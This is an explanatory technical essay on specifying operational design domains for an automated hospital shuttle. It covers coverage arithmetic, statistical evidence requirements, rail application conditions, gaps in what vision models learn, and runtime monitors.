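Graydon proposes restricting context to definitions. A reader should be able to replace each defined term with its definition and judge the resulting argument. "The sensors can see pedestrians at the crossing" fails this test because it doesn't define any word in the claim. Graydon reworks a published argument for an insulin pump in this way. The original attached a list of credible hazards as context. The new version adds a separate claim that the hazard log contains all credible hazards, and that claim needs its own evidence.

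The restriction makes arguments wordier, which Graydon accepts. SCSC's 2021 standard does not include the restriction and still allows context to limit a claim's scope. A developer can choose to follow the stricter rule, and this is worth doing for operating conditions because the test takes seconds.

Choosing between an assumption and a claim takes more judgement, and it helps to work out how wrong the condition could be before the main claim fails. Suppose that within the rain limit the shuttle has 0.5 failures per 10,000 trips when the hedge is short and 5 when it is overgrown. The average stays below 1 only if the hedge is overgrown on fewer than 11% of trips, or about 40 days a year. One summer without trimming would exceed that, so the hedge needs a claim with evidence. What ambulance drivers know can stay an assumption, as long as the ambulance service has agreed to it in writing.

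If the developer cannot get the evidence, SCSC advises weakening the claim or bounding it more carefully, and rechecking every claim above it. It also warns against limiting the claim too much, since "The system is safe on Tuesdays" may not be enough to approve a service. If the shuttle's developer drops heavier rain from the claim, the argument no longer supports the all-weather service the hospital asked for, and the hospital needs to know that before it cancels the buses.

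## Choosing how specific the conditions should be

Each condition that the shuttle's developer adds makes the safety claim narrower and easier to support, but it also excludes some trips and gives the hospital one more thing to check. If the developer leaves a condition out, the claim covers more trips, but the average risk can hide a dangerous minority of them. The developer has no natural place to stop adding detail. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) notes that the relevant attributes depend on the level of detail, and that some standards might include the type of asphalt because it affects how a vehicle handles. A developer could also specify the asphalt's age.

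### What each condition costs in coverage

A long list of conditions can rule out much of a service even if each condition is lenient. Suppose each condition holds on 97% of trips, independently of the others. Ten conditions then all hold on 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 74% of trips, and twenty on 0.97²⁰ ≈ 54%. Of its 200 trips a day, the shuttle could run about 147 with ten conditions and 109 with twenty.

Real conditions affect each other, which changes these figures. Coverage would be 97% if all ten conditions broke on the same trips, and 70% if no two ever broke on the same trip, because the losses would then add up to 30%. With twenty conditions, the range is 40% to 97%.

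*Bridging Data-Driven and Knowledge-Driven Approaches for Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2023) describes both positive and negative links between conditions. Darkness, heavy rain and thick fog may all limit how fast traffic moves, so weather and speed conditions tend to change together. High wind keeps fog thin, so the limits on wind and fog are seldom exceeded at the same time.

At the hospital, one storm could break five conditions. It could exceed the rain limit, make people run for the crossing, slow the video link, overload the remote worker with requests and dirty the sensors. If those five always break together, on the same 3% of trips, and the other five are independent, coverage is 0.97⁶ = 83%. Ice and heavier rain rarely occur on the same trip, so the coverage lost to both is nearly the sum of their separate losses.

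The rain limit alone rules out 10% of the shuttle's trips. With nine other independent conditions, each met on 97% of trips, coverage would be 0.9 × 0.97⁹ = 68%. Once the service has a trip log, the developer should count the trips on which every condition held instead of multiplying, because the count reflects any correlations between the conditions.

### How much real use an ODD covers

Several road studies come close to measuring coverage of ordinary travel, but they measure something else.

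Some studies count test driving, such as L3Pilot, a European trial in which participants drove more than 70 prototype cars a total of 400,000 km, half of it in automated mode. That share doesn't measure how much everyday driving the ODD covers, because people in a trial do not choose their journeys as commuters do. But the trial found that the cars' ODDs were fragmented. According to CORDIS, the EU's research database, a prototype travelling from A to B encounters a number of ODD factors, so automated driving is available only for parts of the journey.

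When an ODD is fragmented, its coverage depends on whether it is measured by distance or by journey. If each kilometre of a 10 km journey has a 97% chance of being inside the ODD, independently of the others, the ODD covers 97% of the distance but only 74% of journeys are entirely inside it. Coverage by distance is a suitable measure for a car whose driver can take over outside the ODD. The hospital's shuttle has nobody to take over, so its coverage should be measured by complete journeys.

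In *Are current roads ready for highly automated driving?*, Tengilimoglu, Carsten and Wadud (2024) rated sections of road in Leeds on features such as markings, lighting and nearby trees, and asked experts how much each feature mattered. They left the effect on people's travel to later work. Calculating coverage from road scores requires weighting each score by traffic, since a busy junction matters more than an empty lane.

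A developer can find some of the weights. NIST (2022), the US standards agency, funded an online tool that gives monthly weather, route types and other ODD elements for 30 American cities. The method for combining such data was less settled. *Towards the definition of metrics for the assessment of operational design domains* (2023) explains that formats for writing ODDs were available before there was a solid method for calculating figures such as the percentage of a region's roads inside an ODD.

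Some published percentages are assumptions. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) supposes that fair weather and moderate speeds might make up about 30% of typical traffic scenarios. It defines this number as the fraction of the domain that the developer excludes, but then uses it as the fraction that remains. Anyone who borrows the figure and follows the definition would wrongly conclude that 70% remains.

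Coverage can also fall after launch, so a developer's earlier measurement may be too high. Hi-Drive, a later European project, studied automated cars whose ODDs included motorways and urban roads but not rural ones. When Hi-Drive modelled travel in Bavaria with half of all cars automated, the distance driven by car rose by almost 5%. Lehtonen and Innamaa (2026), in *Impacts of automated driving*, report that the increase was larger outside the ODD than inside it, partly because traffic took other routes.

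Clinical studies can be more direct, because researchers can count the patients whose data a system cannot use. *Implementing and evaluating a fully functional AI-enabled model* describes an eye-screening service that recruited 231 patients. A human auditor could grade neither eye in four patients and only one eye in eight others. A condition requiring at least one gradable eye would therefore cover 98% of patients, and a condition requiring two would cover 95%. These figures concern only image quality, and all 231 patients described themselves as Caucasian, so a clinic with different patients would need its own count.

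### How much evidence each condition needs

A developer who divides the claim into smaller ones needs evidence for each. Suppose the shuttle completes n trips without a failure, that each trip has the same unknown chance p of a failure, and that no trip affects another. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the developer can rule out any p that would have given the clean record less than a 5% chance. The highest p that remains satisfies

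(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The shuttle needs about 30,000 failure-free trips, or 150 days of service, to support the claim of fewer than one failure per 10,000 trips.

Even a good shuttle would probably fail at least once in 30,000 trips. If its true rate is 0.5 failures per 10,000 trips, half of what the claim allows, it will average 1.5 failures over those trips and have only a 22% chance of none. If it fails once, the developer needs about 47,000 trips in total, or 237 days, to support the claim.

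Now suppose the developer divides the trips by five yes-or-no conditions: whether the road is wet, whether it is dark, whether the crossing is busy, whether there are roadworks, and whether the shuttle is full. These make 2⁵ = 32 combinations. If all 32 are equally common, proving that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 in each combination would take 32 × 30,000 = 960,000 failure-free trips, or about 13 years. If a combination occurs on only 1% of trips, the shuttle must make 3 million trips, which would take about 41 years, to collect 30,000 in that combination.

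*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes the same problem for driverless cars. Some systems must be so reliable that proving it from failure-free operation alone would take an infeasible amount of testing, so developers have to add other evidence. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) compares statistical methods for vehicle safety and likewise gives the extensive mileage required as the drawback of relying on failure-free miles.

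Both works discuss Conservative Bayesian Inference. In this method, the developer states a belief that the engineering evidence justified before the test, but does not have to specify a full probability distribution. The method updates every distribution that fits this belief and gives the result least favourable to the system.

A simple version shows how much this can save. Suppose design analysis justifies 90% confidence that the shuttle has at most 0.5 failures per 10,000 trips. In the least favourable case, the rate is exactly 0.5 with a probability of 0.9, and just above 1 with a probability of 0.1. After n failure-free trips, the odds that the claim is true are

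9 · exp(n / 20,000) to 1

A confidence of 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. Reaching those odds takes about 15,000 trips, or 75 days instead of 150. But if the design analysis justifies only 50% confidence, the developer needs about 59,000 trips, nearly twice as many as under the rule of three. The method therefore helps only a developer with strong engineering evidence, and reviewers should ask how the developer justified the 90% confidence.

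### Testing combinations

Testing takes much less time if the aim is to find faults rather than measure a rate. If a fault appears whenever two particular conditions occur together, testers only have to include every pair of conditions in at least one run. For the five conditions above, six runs are enough.

| Run | Road | Light | Crossing | Roadworks | Shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Day | Quiet | No | Empty |
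| 2 | Wet | Dark | Busy | No | Empty |
| 3 | Wet | Dark | Quiet | Yes | Empty |
| 4 | Wet | Day | Busy | No | Full |
| 5 | Dry | Dark | Quiet | Yes | Full |
| 6 | Dry | Day | Busy | Yes | Full |

For any two columns, the six runs include all four combinations of their values, for a total of 40 combinations across all pairs of columns.

However, the runs include only 55 of the 80 ways to combine values from three columns. For example, the shuttle is never full on a wet road in the dark, so if its brakes are too weak only when all three conditions coincide, the tests will miss the fault. The runs also don't establish a failure rate, because with n = 1, the equation for a clean record rules out only rates above 95%.

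This kind of coverage counts the combinations tested, whereas coverage of actual deployment counts trips, so either can be high while the other is low. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) presents a way to measure coverage of combinations in recorded drives. The method uses a branching tree to sort the drives into classes by their features, then counts the classes the recordings include. The paper tests it on simulated city driving. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that an ODD is too complex for trees, and instead describes the objects in it, their properties and the logical relations between them.

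The more general description should capture more situations, because a tree is better suited to features than to relations such as "the van hides the cyclist". But *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* accepts that nobody can enumerate every driving situation. Both methods start from features that somebody has chosen, so a drive past an overgrown hedge counts as an ordinary drive if nobody has included hedges as a feature.

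### What an average hides

Pooling the trips and proving one figure for all of them would avoid 13 years of testing, but that figure is valid only for the mix of conditions in the test.

Suppose the shuttle makes its 30,000 failure-free trips in a dry season, with only 300 of them in heavier rain. The pooled bound is 3/30,000, or 1 failure per 10,000 trips, as the developer hoped. For heavier rain alone, the bound is 3/300, or 1%, which is 100 times as high. The evidence is consistent with a shuttle that never fails in dry weather but fails on 1% of trips in heavier rain.

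Such a shuttle still meets the claim while heavier rain makes up 1% of trips, since 1% of 1% is 1 in 10,000. If a wet season raises heavier rain to 20% of trips, the shuttle's failure rate becomes 20% of 1%, or 20 in 10,000. The overall bound is therefore 20 times as high, although the shuttle and its test record haven't changed. To support the original claim for the wet season, the developer would need about 6,000 failure-free trips in heavier rain and 24,000 in other weather.

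The shuttle's true rates are less extreme, at 0.5 failures per 10,000 trips in dry weather or light rain and 8 in heavier rain. But the 300 rainy trips would probably not reveal the difference, because there is a 79% chance that none of them would have a failure. In the wet season, the overall rate would be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 8 = 2 per 10,000, twice what the developer claims.

A change in the mix of patients has a similar effect in medicine. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model* tested software for detecting bleeding in the skull on CT scans. According to the product specification, 94.1% of the patients it flagged had a bleed. In routine use at an emergency department, 56.7% did. About half the patients in the vendor's data had a bleed, compared with 12% in the department, and the study suggests this difference could explain the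 gap.

The lower share of patients with bleeds explains most of the drop in correct flags. If half of all patients have a bleed and 94.1% of flags are correct, the software is about 16 times as likely to flag a patient with a bleed as one without. When 12% of patients have bleeds, the odds that a flag is correct are 16 × 12/88, or about 2.2 to 1, so 69% of flags should be correct. The remaining 12 percentage points must come from something else, such as different scans or the chance variation that comes with having only 52 patients with bleeds in the study.

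Sorting failures by condition helps only if the developer also knows how often each condition occurred. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports that 2.8% of crashes involving automated vehicles in California happened in rain, but has no data on what share of their driving was in rain. If that share was 10%, the crash rate in rain was about a quarter of the rate in other weather, but if it was 0.5%, the crash rate in rain was nearly six times the rate in other weather.

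*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes a middle course for a system that moves to a new city or operates in new weather. Its version of Conservative Bayesian Inference combines evidence from before the change with weighted evidence from after it, so the developer needs fewer new trips than if it discarded the old ones. That could shorten the shuttle's wet-season test, but the developer still has to record the weather on each trip to know when the mix of weather has changed.

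Pooling can also hide who bears the risk. Koopman and Widen argue that the driverless car industry should not judge safety by net risk alone, partly because a system can shift risk onto vulnerable people. Suppose 5% of the shuttle's trips meet a wheelchair user at the crossing, with 10 failures per 10,000 of those trips and 0.4 per 10,000 of the rest. The average is 0.88 per 10,000, so the claim holds, but the risk is 25 times as high when a wheelchair user is at the crossing. At a hospital, that difference is enough to justify stating the condition separately and fixing the cause.

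### Trips that slip outside

A narrow claim can be true and still describe the service badly. Suppose 5% of the shuttle's trips take place outside the stated conditions because nobody notices or nobody stops them. The failure rate is 1 in 10,000 inside the conditions and 1 in 100 outside. The overall rate is then

0.95 × 1/10,000 + 0.05 × 1/100 ≈ 6/10,000

which is about six times the stated rate. The hospital would see about 43 failures a year instead of seven, and 84% of them would happen outside the conditions. To keep the overall rate below twice the stated one, no more than about 1% of trips, or two a day, can slip outside.

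Adding conditions makes this harder because the service then has to stop more trips. If there are ten independent conditions and each is met on 97% of possible trips, 26% of possible trips fail at least one. If the service stops 95% of those, the ones it misses make up 1.7% of the trips that run, and the overall failure rate is 2.7 times the stated one. With twenty conditions, the missed trips make up 4% and the overall rate is five times the stated one. This calculation makes the longer list look worse than it should, since the failure rate inside the conditions should fall as the developer excludes more hazards. But it is reasonable when the added conditions make little difference to risk.

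Medical studies can hide the same problem by leaving out unusable data. *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy* tested software that looks for eye damage caused by diabetes. The software grades every image, however poor. It normally asks the operator to retake a bad one, but the researchers did not use that function. They excluded patients from the analysis if a human grader could not grade either eye. Their accuracy figures therefore describe the software together with a human check. A clinic without an equivalent check would also act on the software's grades for the kind of images the study excluded.

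Exclusion is reasonable if readers can see how much it removes. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (CONSORT-AI) recommends that trials state which patients and which input data they accept. *Artificial Intelligence in Acute Coronary Syndromes*, a review of AI in heart care, recommends that studies report the share of examinations they excluded or could not analyse. A safety case could likewise report coverage and the measured share of leaked trips next to the failure rate.

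### What rail engineers learned about long lists

Rail suppliers have long had to manage this trade-off. If a supplier cannot make a signalling unit completely safe on its own, it passes the remaining safety requirement, as an application condition, to whoever installs or runs the unit. They must then either prove that the condition holds or pass it on to the next user. The European standard for this work is EN 50129 (NEN, 2018).

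According to the standard, an item with many application conditions depends on many other items and can take a lot of effort to integrate. Suppose a signalling project buys ten units from different suppliers, each with 20 conditions, so the installer has 200 to deal with. If staff have a 1% chance of wrongly marking each condition as done, they will leave two hazards open on average, and the chance of leaving at least one open is 87%.

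A strict condition can also make a product hard to use. If a unit needs a cabinet that stays below 30 °C, for instance, the railway may have to install air conditioning beside a remote line. An ambiguous condition can be more dangerous than a missing one, because people believe they have dealt with the hazard. For example, a supplier may write "inspect regularly" and mean weekly, while the maintainer reads it as yearly.

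EN 50129 names six faults that make application conditions more work than they need to be. Each could occur at the hospital:

- The entry is only information, such as "the shuttle has four cameras".
- Better design would remove the need for it. Nurses would not have to hold the shuttle while patients sit down if it waited until everyone was seated.
- It lacks necessary information, such as "trim the hedge" without a height.
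- Nobody can comply with it, as with "no one runs near the crossing".
- It is unclear to the person who must apply it, like "light rain".
- People wrongly believe that it is in force, for example because the gardening contract ended last year.

The standard also requires the supplier to link every application condition to at least one hazard that could occur, or become much more likely, if the condition fails. If the supplier cannot find such a hazard, either the entry is not an application condition or the hazard analysis is incomplete. This test takes little effort, removes unnecessary entries, and can reveal unrecorded hazards.

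Suppliers should keep the list of application conditions to the necessary minimum and put it in a single document. Each entry must name the type of recipient, such as the maintainer, and that recipient must be able to understand it without other documents. Suppliers do not have to repeat general laws that users must follow anyway. A new edition, BSI's *BS EN 50129* (2026), came out in May 2026, and its list of significant technical changes does not mention application conditions.

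### A rule for adding a condition

The arithmetic and the rail standard support the rule that a developer should add a condition when it separates situations with materially different risk, a person or sensor can observe it in time, and someone can act on it.

To judge whether the difference in risk is material, the developer can compare the share of failures a condition prevents with the share of trips it excludes. The shuttle's rain limit excludes 10% of trips and prevents 64% of failures, so it is worth having. Suppose half the route has old asphalt, and trips there have 0.52 failures per 10,000, compared with 0.48 on the new asphalt. Excluding the old asphalt would remove half the service and prevent 52% of failures, which is hardly better than cancelling trips at random. Because this comparison uses totals, it can miss a group of people who face much higher risk, like the wheelchair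 users, so the developer should also add a condition if it separates out such a group.

Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri (2024), in *A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles*, also start from risk. They take the wide domain in which a vehicle might operate and exclude the unsafe parts. This method satisfies the first part of the rule, but not necessarily the second.

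Aigner, Kulmala and Ulrich (2019), in *Vehicle fleet penetrations and ODD coverage of NRA-relevant automation functions*, give an example from motorways. Road crews protect their work zones with safety trailers, and at the time, cooperative adaptive cruise control did not recognise a trailer that stood diagonally across a lane. Aigner and colleagues attribute this to manufacturers choosing narrow ODDs that leave out tricky cases. A manufacturer could write "no diagonal trailers" into the ODD, but the cruise control cannot detect when it meets one. Such a condition is therefore not allowed under the rule, and the manufacturer still has a fault to fix.

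The same reasoning applies to people who run towards the hospital's crossing. "People approach at walking pace" is useless as a limit because the sensors detect a runner too late for the shuttle to stop. The developer has to make the shuttle either detect people 7.6 m from its path, the distance a runner covers at 4 m/s in the 1.9 seconds the shuttle takes to stop, or drive past the crossing at 3.6 km/h.

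| Candidate condition | Materially different risk? | Observable in time? | Can someone act? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain of up to 2.5 mm an hour | Yes | Yes, with the gauge | Yes, the remote worker stops the shuttles | Add it |
| Hedge no higher than 70 cm | Yes | Yes, with the marked stick | Yes, the gardeners trim it | Add it |
| New asphalt only | Hardly | Yes | Yes, by changing the route | Leave it out |
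| People approach at walking pace | Yes | No | No | Change the design |
| Ambulance drivers know the shuttle will not pull over | Probably | Only through training records | Yes, the ambulance service briefs them | Record it as an assumption |

If a condition separates risk but fails one of the other two tests, the developer must not simply delete it. The claim would still cover the trips that the condition describes, and failures on those trips would count against the claim. A reviewer therefore needs to see either a new design or an openly stated assumption.

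A serious weakness of the rule is that the developer must know how risky a condition is before deciding whether to state it, and developers have the least data on rare conditions. The shuttle would have to make about 3,700 trips in heavier rain, or half a year's worth of trips, for the developer to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. Software that has worked so far can also fail when conditions change, as when software that had worked on Ariane 4 brought down Ariane 5. A developer who assumes that a condition makes no difference because it has caused no failures yet will leave out the conditions that are both rare and dangerous.

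The developer can partly solve this by judging a rare condition by the upper bound on its failure rate instead of its record. After 300 clean trips, the bound for heavier rain is still 1%, so the developer should treat it as a separate condition until there is better evidence. But this rule puts every rare circumstance on the list, such as a brass band playing in the car park. The developer can shorten the list by requiring a mechanism, which is a reason the condition would change grip, visibility or reaction time. This would keep rain and probably remove the band. The test works for brakes and hedges, but a trained vision model can fail on particular images for reasons no engineer would think to ask about.

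## When the written domain and the learned domain differ

Engineers describe an ODD in terms such as rain, darkness and road layout, but a vehicle's camera software receives only arrays of numbers, and training adjusts it to respond to patterns in them. Ryan and McDermid argue that a trained model therefore has its own operating domain, which may not match the written one. This learned domain is the set of inputs on which the model performs well. If engineers base all their tests on the written ODD, they can miss the mismatch and become falsely confident.

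Ryan and McDermid give the example of YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, labelling street art on a building as a bus. A driver would see paint on a wall. An ODD is unlikely to mention murals unless somebody has already seen this mistake.

Suppose 1% of the people who use the hospital's crossing wear a certain kind of clothing, and the shuttle's camera model misses all of them but detects everyone else. If people in that clothing cross in all weathers and at all hours, the model detects 99% of people in dry weather, in rain, by day and after dark, and would do the same in any weather category the developer added.

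### Clothing that drivers notice and cars miss

Kidd and Spivey (2025) found something similar on a test track. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, they drove three 2023 cars at 40 km/h towards a mannequin on a crosswalk at night, varying the street lighting and the mannequin's clothes over 167 runs. The table gives the average reduction in speed with low beams and 20 lux of street lighting, the level US federal guidance recommends.

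| Clothing | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 39% | 84% | 100% |
| White | 62% | 32% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket | 0% | 62% | 100% |
| Black with reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US group, the Honda and the Mazda never slowed for a dummy wearing reflective strips on its limbs and joints, whatever the lighting. Such strips help drivers recognise a walking person. Yet the Honda had earned an "advanced" rating in the IIHS's standard night test, in which the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers, according to *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025).

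The study was small, and Kidd and Spivey do not know why the two cars failed. The strips were on black clothing, whereas road workers usually wear them on fluorescent fabric. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) tested four newer cars with strips on fluorescent clothing. The clothing did not worsen the cars' performance in daylight, but at night its effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, depending on the car. At the hospital, ambulance crews are the people most likely to wear such clothing.

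The Subaru stopped in time in all but one run, so reflective clothing does not make every system fail. The result also means engineers cannot learn about one system's gaps by testing another.

### Estimating the model's uncertainty

Ryan and McDermid propose that engineers design the model from the written ODD, then "interrogate" it to find where it fails, and use those gaps to refine the ODD. They would retrain the model only if a gap is severe and no other part of the system can handle it better. They are unsure how feasible this is. The hard part is translating a model's internal numbers into something a safety engineer can use. Their paper contains no experiment, but other researchers have tried several ways of interrogating a model.

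One way is to measure how uncertain the model is. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) combines such a measure with the ODD of a self-parking car. It starts from a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian hidden behind an object, and traces the causes in a fault tree, a diagram of which events must combine to produce the hazard. It then links the causes to measurable conditions, such as light in lux or visibility in metres.

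A Bayesian network built from the fault tree then links the conditions to the probability that the detector works. Experts set the initial probabilities, and simulation data can update them. The network also accounts for how well the training data cover the relevant scenarios and for the detector's uncertainty. The software recalculates confidence in the detector as the weather changes.

The software measures uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, running the same image through the detector many times and switching off a random selection of the network's units each time. If the shuttle's detector gave a person a score near 0.95 on every run, its uncertainty would be low. Scores scattered between 0.3 and 0.9 would indicate high uncertainty. But every run uses the same trained network, so they can all give the same wrong answer. If every run labelled the mural as a bus, the measured uncertainty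 would be low.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also refine the ODD's limits with a decision tree, which learns yes-or-no rules from simulated drives. Some of the published rules are hard to use. Under the same limits on light, fog and sun angle, one rule puts speeds above 43.79 km/h outside the ODD, while another puts speeds above 56.64 km/h inside it if rain stays below a certain level. They demonstrated the method in a driving simulator but report no figures for accuracy or safety, so it remains a proposal.

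### Measuring distance from the training data

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, published in April 2026, does report figures. This study trained a detector to find runways in images from a landing aircraft and compared three ways of rejecting images on which it might fail:

- The ODD check rejects an image if the aircraft's position or attitude is outside the written limits.
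- The training-data check measures brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are). It rejects an image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
- The model check records the detector's internal values when it is right during training, and rejects detections whose values fall outside those ranges.

The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the detector's training data. The detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images, by a strict standard for locating the runway. Wrong results on images that passed the ODD check made up 15.6% of the test set, so about three quarters of the errors were inside the written limits. Using all three checks reduced the 15.6% to 10.5%, but the checks also rejected correct results on 31% of all images.

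These figures look worse given how many images the checks rejected. The ODD check rejected about 20% of the images, and the detector was wrong on 22% of those, compared with 20% of the images that passed. Being inside the written limits therefore barely predicted whether the detector was right. The three checks together rejected 41%. Rejecting 41% at random would have left errors on about 12% of the test set, not much more than the 10.5% that the checks left.

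The model check did best on these images. About 38% of its rejections were errors, nearly twice the detector's overall error rate.

This is the clearest evidence here for Ryan and McDermid's argument, though it comes from one small detector. The ODD check also covered only position and attitude, because the images had no weather data. A check that included fog might have done better.

A second test added fog, noise and other degradations to the images. The heaviest artificial fog raised the detector's error rate from 20% to 29%. The mildest random noise, which a faulty camera might produce, raised it to 32%, and the heaviest to 82%. The severity scales for fog and noise are not equivalent, but a developer who considered only weather would have missed the larger increase in errors. Noise can occur in clear daylight, which is inside the written ODD.

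The training-data check rejected almost every noisy image, including those the detector had handled correctly. The model check, which had done best on ordinary images, caught only about 6% of the errors under the heaviest noise. The study concludes that such checks still reject too many good inputs to be used in safety-critical systems.

An ODD derived from operating records, as Christensen and colleagues propose, would not solve this problem either.

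### Searching for groups with high error

A rejected image doesn't tell an engineer what to write in a safety case. For that, the developer needs a group of failures with something recognisable in common. *GH-ESD* (2025) gives the usual definition of such an error slice. A group S is an error slice if

error rate in S − overall error rate > τ

where τ is a threshold that the developer chooses. Collecting all the failures into one group would satisfy this easily but explain nothing.

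*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of attributes like those in an ODD to search for groups of images on which a vision model has unusually high error. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, labels each image with attributes such as "dark clothing". A search program then checks every attribute and every pair of attributes.

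CLIP's labels are often wrong, which hides weaknesses by mixing easy images into the difficult group. Gannamaneni and colleagues correct for this after checking 60 labels per attribute by hand. Let e₁ be the error rate among images that have the label and e₀ the rate among the rest. Let p be the share of "yes" labels that are right and q the share of "no" labels that are right. If the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the tested model's mistakes, the true error rate for the group is

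(e₁ · q − e₀ · (1 − p)) / (p + q − 1)

Suppose the shuttle's camera model misses 8% of people labelled as carrying umbrellas and 2% of everyone else, and that p = 0.7 and q = 0.95. The corrected miss rate for people with umbrellas is (0.076 − 0.006) / 0.65, or about 11%.

Gannamaneni and colleagues tried the method on 202,599 photographs of celebrities, which already had reliable labels. The model under test recognised a person in 94% of them. For women in hats, the model failed 69% of the time, often returning "artifact". The estimate of that error rate was 38% using CLIP's labels alone and 61% after the correction.

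They then tested models trained for driving. One failed on about 6% of pedestrians overall but on an estimated 22% of those in its worst group, which contained 14% of all pedestrians. Another failed on 1.5% overall and 10% in its worst group. Partly hidden bodies, skin colour and clothing colour recurred in the descriptions of the weak groups. A pooled detection rate would hide these differences, as it could hide the shuttle's higher risk to wheelchair users.

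The method finds only weaknesses that involve attributes on the list. Other methods group images by a model's internal values and need no list, so they could find weaknesses that the list does not cover. One of them, Spotlight, found a group of 4,050 celebrity photographs on which the model's error rate was 92%, but Gannamaneni and colleagues looked through a sample and found it hard to say what set the group apart. Such a result would show the shuttle's developer that a gap exists, but the developer could not tell the hospital under what conditions to expect it.

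### What the written ODD is still for

People can act on a written ODD. The remote worker can stop the shuttles when rain exceeds 2.5 mm an hour, and a regulator can check the route on a map. Neither could apply a rule about the internal values of a neural network. Ryan and McDermid accept this, since their own method starts from the written ODD. They dispute how much more effort engineers should put into refining it and testing against it.

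They expect more data and more unusual test cases to "plug a few more holes" at best. AAA's results suggest this is too pessimistic. In its 2019 tests, no car avoided the pedestrian target at night, but in 2025, newer versions of the cars avoided it in 60% of runs. Darkness is a condition people name, and manufacturers had worked on it. But the same cars varied widely when the target wore reflective clothing at night, so progress on a named condition can still leave failures within it.

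The learned domain is also a poor replacement for the written ODD because it changes with retraining. Retraining the shuttle's model on people in reflective strips might fix that gap but make the model worse with umbrellas, while the written ODD stayed the same. Ryan and McDermid recognise this problem, which is one reason they want engineers to retrain less often. A developer who retrains every month would need a way to repeat the search each time.

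### Keeping both in the safety case

The developer can keep the written conditions and list the known gaps beneath them, with a protection for each. For the shuttle, part of the list might be:

| Written condition | Known gap inside it | How the developer found it | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any hour of service | The camera model misses people in reflective strips after dark | A search for high-error groups, then track tests | A laser scanner detects any person-sized object near the path |
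| Rain of up to 2.5 mm an hour | The model has no training images of rain after dark | A comparison of the training images with the ODD | Radar covers detection in rain after dark |
| The hospital campus | The model labels a mural on the clinic wall as a bus | Test drives along the route | The shuttle brakes hard for a "bus" only if the scanner confirms an object |
| Clean sensors at the start of each day | An ageing camera produces noise that cleaning does not remove | Tests on degraded images | Night staff photograph a test card and replace a noisy camera |

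Each protection is a claim in the safety argument and needs its own evidence, such as track tests of the scanner with people wearing reflective strips.

The developer also has to work out how reliable each protection must be. Suppose the shuttle meets somebody in reflective strips after dark on 2% of trips, and the camera model misses that person 30% of the time. Safety then depends on the scanner on 60 trips in every 10,000. If the shuttle's other failures already come to 0.5 per 10,000 trips, the scanner can fail on at most 0.5 of those 60 trips, or about one in 120. A scanner that fails on one in 100 would bring the total to 1.1 and make the main claim false. The scanner's failure rate also has to be measured on people the camera misses, because whatever confuses the camera might confuse the scanner too.

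The developer cannot list undiscovered gaps in the table, but can report which conditions it barely searched. In *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, Hüger (2026) proposes a protocol in which engineers define risky groups of images, examine those first, and report the results along with which groups have too little evidence. In a trial with 1,000 street images, only two were night scenes and three had glare. A good overall score on those images would provide almost no evidence about driving at night.

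The trial's headline result is less useful. The detector had "critical failures" in 98.5% of 200 images chosen by risk, compared with 34% of a random sample. But a failure counted as critical only if the image belonged to one of the risky groups, and only 37% of all the images did, so a random sample was unlikely to score much higher. The detector missed 87% of pedestrians in the images chosen by risk and 96% in the random sample. One likely reason is that the detector's output helped to define the groups, so an image in which it detected nobody was less likely to count as risky. Hüger acknowledges that the labels and the detector can fail in the same ways. The shuttle's developer should therefore label at least some of the images by hand.

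The table of gaps should name the model version it describes. Before installing a new version, the developer can test it on a fixed set of images for each known gap and then search again for new gaps. By the rule of three, the developer needs about 300 separate images of people in reflective strips, with no misses, to show with 95% confidence that the new version misses fewer than 1% of such people. Until the developer has shown this, the gap and its protection stay in the safety case.

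## Keeping operation inside the conditions and revising them

The conditions in the shuttle's safety case protect people only if someone or something acts on them. If the remote worker ignores the rain alarm, the developer can use the limit of 2.5 mm an hour only to say afterwards that the shuttle was outside its ODD. The developer therefore has to show how the service will stay inside its conditions, and has to change them when experience shows they are wrong.

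### Locks, monitors and instructions

A technical lock stops the system from operating unless a condition holds. For example, a lock could keep the shuttle in the depot until it has the current route map. A lock is credible when the system can check the condition reliably before it starts, the condition will not change during operation, and users cannot easily bypass the lock.

Rain can begin during a trip, so a lock at the depot is not enough. The shuttle also needs a monitor that checks the condition while the shuttle drives, and a fallback. This combination is credible when the monitor detects an ODD exit early enough for the fallback to work and the fallback leaves people safer than carrying on would.

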